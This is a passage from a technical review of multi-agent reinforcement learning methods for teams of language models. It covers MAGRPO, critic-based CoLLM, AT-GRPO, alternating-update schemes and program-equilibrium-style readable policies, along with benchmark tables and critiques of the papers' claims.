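*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as an older decentralised policy gradient with a group average as its baseline. The earlier argument about a common reward therefore applies, and simultaneous updates increase a single shared objective if the steps are small and the gradients are accurate.

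Crediting each model accurately is difficult because a model is also penalized for its partner's mistakes. Suppose that in four samples the main program is right in the first two, the helper is right in the first and third, and the team earns 1 only when both are right. The returns are 1, 0, 0 and 0. After the average return of 0.25 is subtracted, the correct main program in the second sample gets −0.25, the same as the wrong ones. Correct main programs still average 0.25, compared with −0.25 for wrong ones, but it takes many samples to see this difference reliably.

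In the coding tests, one model with 3 billion parameters wrote the helper function and another of the same size wrote the main program. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a single model with 7 billion parameters on the same kind of problem. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems. CoopHumanEval contains the HumanEval problems that two programmers could sensibly divide, plus some additional ones. The table gives the percentage of tests passed, averaged over ten runs.

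| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One larger model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| One larger model, trained | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two models in parallel, untrained | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, with error reports between turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

In the fairest comparison, where every system gets one turn, the trained pair beats the trained single model on CoopHumanEval but loses to it on HumanEval. The last row also includes the benefit of error reports, which the single model did not get.

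On CoopHumanEval, training raised the single model's result by 3.3 points and the one-turn pair's by 31.1, while the pair's score for making proper use of the helper rose from 24.0 to 83.7. These gains are hard to explain by better programming alone, so the models evidently learned to fit their code together. This could have happened without both models adapting. Liu and colleagues found that the main model typically wrote backup logic in case the helper failed, which it could have learned with a frozen helper.

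MAGRPO's results look even better in writing, but the scoring rule rewards suitable lengths, shared vocabulary and transition words. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, compares MAGRPO with a single trained model. On summaries, the single model scored 30.3 before training and 91.7 after it, against 93.5 for MAGRPO. The comparison is rough because the single model's score left out measures designed for cooperation, but most of the gain probably came from training on the scoring rule. The clearest advantage of MAGRPO's pair of models was speed, at 1.8 seconds per summary against 4.1 for the single model.

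### What a critic needs to read

The 2026 paper was mainly about critics. MAGRPO becomes expensive over several turns because it samples a new group of responses after each earlier response. With $K$ samples at each point, $n$ models and $H$ turns, one episode takes

$$\frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}$$

responses. Two models with four samples and four turns would need 680, so Liu and colleagues used two samples in their longer tasks, which needs 60 but gives noisier estimates. A critic can replace much of this sampling. In their method, CoLLM, the critic reads either every model's history or only one model's.

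They tried both kinds on coding, with two turns, and on two building tasks in the video game Minecraft, with four turns. The score for the building tasks is the overlap between the finished structure and the plan. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Method | Coding | Building words | Building a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| One larger model with a critic | 62.5 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
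| CoLLM, local critics | 59.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| CoLLM, central critic | 75.2 | 68.5 | 52.7 |

In coding, MAGRPO did almost as well as the central critic but took about 5,000 steps to settle, compared with 2,000 for the central critic. The local critics did not converge in the building tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to non-stationarity that builds up over the four turns. Old data can't be the cause, because the method empties its replay buffer before every episode.

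Still, a central critic also receives the partner's prompts and responses, which would make its estimates more accurate even if the partner never changed. Training one model with a local critic and a frozen partner would distinguish between the two explanations. If the critic still failed to converge, the partner's learning could not be the cause. In StarCraft, by contrast, independent PPO did well with critics that received only one agent's observations.

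### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Zhao and colleagues adapted GRPO in another way. GRPO compares responses to identical prompts, but after the first turn each agent's prompt contains what the team has already written. If the team samples four complete conversations, the second-turn prompts all differ. Each group then contains only one response, whose reward equals the group average, so the difference GRPO uses for training is zero.

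AT-GRPO samples four responses from each agent at every turn. It scores each response by the team's reward plus a reward for the agent's own part of the job, compares the four, and continues the conversation from the best one. All four follow the same text from the partners, so differences in their scores don't come from what the partners wrote earlier. The team collects fresh data before each round of updates, and separate models then update in parallel.

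Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On long planning tasks, teams reached 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy, while single agents trained with GRPO reached 14% to 47%. On a set of programming problems, teams using the smaller model beat single-agent GRPO by 5 percentage points. Whether shared or separate weights worked better depended on the task.

These comparisons measure the benefit of working and training as a team, but they don't show how much of it came from agents adapting to each other. The sampling also makes partners look better than they are. If a partner is right half the time, the best of four independent responses is right 94% of the time, provided the score can identify a correct response. An agent that trains on conversations built from the best responses gets little practice at dealing with its partner's mistakes, even though every response is fresh.

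### Updating in turn

In *EviDARL* (2026), one agent gathers evidence from several tables and another uses it to answer questions. Because simultaneous updates would shift each agent's objective, the method trains one agent while the other stays frozen, then switches. It trains the answering agent first, since that agent's success determines the evidence-gatherer's reward.

In *SAT*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) also update agents one after another, but without collecting new data for each. The team produces one batch of responses, and the first agent learns from it. Before the second agent learns, the algorithm corrects the batch for the first agent's update using importance weights, which Foerster and colleagues applied to much older data. The algorithm caps the weights at 1, so a response that the team would now give more often does not count for more.

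A limit $\delta_i$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps each agent close to its old policy. Xie and colleagues prove that one round improves the team's return by at least

$$\sum_i L_i - \frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_i \sqrt{\tfrac12 \delta_i} - \text{estimation error}$$

where $L_i$ is the gain estimated for agent $i$ and $A_{\max}$ the largest advantage. They describe this as a guarantee of steady improvement. But with accurate advantages, the same limit on policy change means that $L_i$ can't exceed $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta_i}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty for each agent is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum, or nine times as large when $\gamma = 0.9$. For any discount factor above one half, the formula can't guarantee an improvement, however small the steps.

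The experimental results are also unclear. In the results table, a team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen models scores 86.3% on a mathematics contest, but the text attributes that score to a Llama team and reports 70.3% for the Qwen team. The Qwen team's starting average in a later test, 56.5, is consistent with the lower figure. The claim that the small team beats a single 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 81.4%, holds only if the table is right. Xie and colleagues did not compare their method with updating the same agents together.

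Training policies alternately can also reduce performance. *JoMoHa* (2026) trains a model together with a second policy that writes its *harness*, the program that surrounds the model while it works. In a run that alternated between the two in long phases, performance rose and then fell. Tests of saved versions showed that the model itself had become less able, and that an unchanged harness had become more harmful as the model changed. In one task, a later model succeeded in 14 turns without a harness but hit the 50-turn limit with the old harness.

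This does not contradict Nekoei and colleagues' proof that taking turns can't lower a shared return. The proof assumes that each learner finds a best response, and a model that loses ability during its own phase has not found one. Shorter phases would at least give each partner less time to drift from the behavior the other has adapted to.

Other schedules fall between the two extremes. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains a model to carry out tasks and predict its own next tool call. It collects fresh data for both skills, then alternates four updates for carrying out tasks with eight for prediction. *IB-RL* (2026) updates two dialogue agents at different rates and sometimes pairs one with an earlier version of the other, so that neither trains only against its partner's latest policy.

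### Policies that partners can read

In all these methods, a model learns about its partners from their responses or from its own rewards. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes that agents instead read each other's policies directly. A partner would struggle to interpret a neural network's weights, so the paper uses short computer programs as policies, which a language model can read and write.

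The idea comes from *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program would cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting a program that defects.

The method that the paper tests, programmatic iterated best response, is simpler:

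1. Both agents start with an initial program.
2. A language model receives the partner's code and writes a program for the first agent.
3. The program runs against the partner's. Error messages, rewards and a record of play go back to the language model as written feedback, which it uses to revise its instructions and write a better program. Its weights don't change.
4. After a set number of revisions, the first agent's program stays fixed and the other agent's turn begins.
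5. At the end, the method returns the pair of programs with the highest total reward.

The language model reads the partner's code while writing the agent's program, but the finished program does not read it. If the partner later changes its program, the agent's program can go out of date, like any other policy, until the language model rewrites it.

The tests used OpenAI's o4-mini on three games with three actions each, including Claus and Boutilier's climbing and penalty games. The agents found the best pair of actions almost at once in all three. This is surprising in the climbing game, where agents that only respond to each other can get stuck at the pair worth 7. To reach the pair worth 11, the agents must have started from a favourable program, or the language model must have aimed for the best joint result instead of just responding to the partner's code. The language model's instructions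 also depend on the game, so it may have found the best pair from the payoffs alone. A test with the partner's code hidden would show whether reading it helped.

The fourth task was a foraging game on a grid, in which both agents had to pick up each item together. Some programs came close to the best known result of about 0.554, but average performance was unstable and fell towards the end. The method returned the programs from the 16th step. Some steps produced no result because the code did not run.

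This works only if an agent discloses its complete, current source code and actually runs that code. Such disclosure reveals far more than a policy fingerprint or an announced intention. The paper considers full disclosure reasonable for agents with a common goal, or when one developer trains both sides of a competitive game. A rival could keep its code secret or publish one program and run another. The method is also harder to apply to teams of language models, because their policies are neural networks and no short program reproduces what they do.
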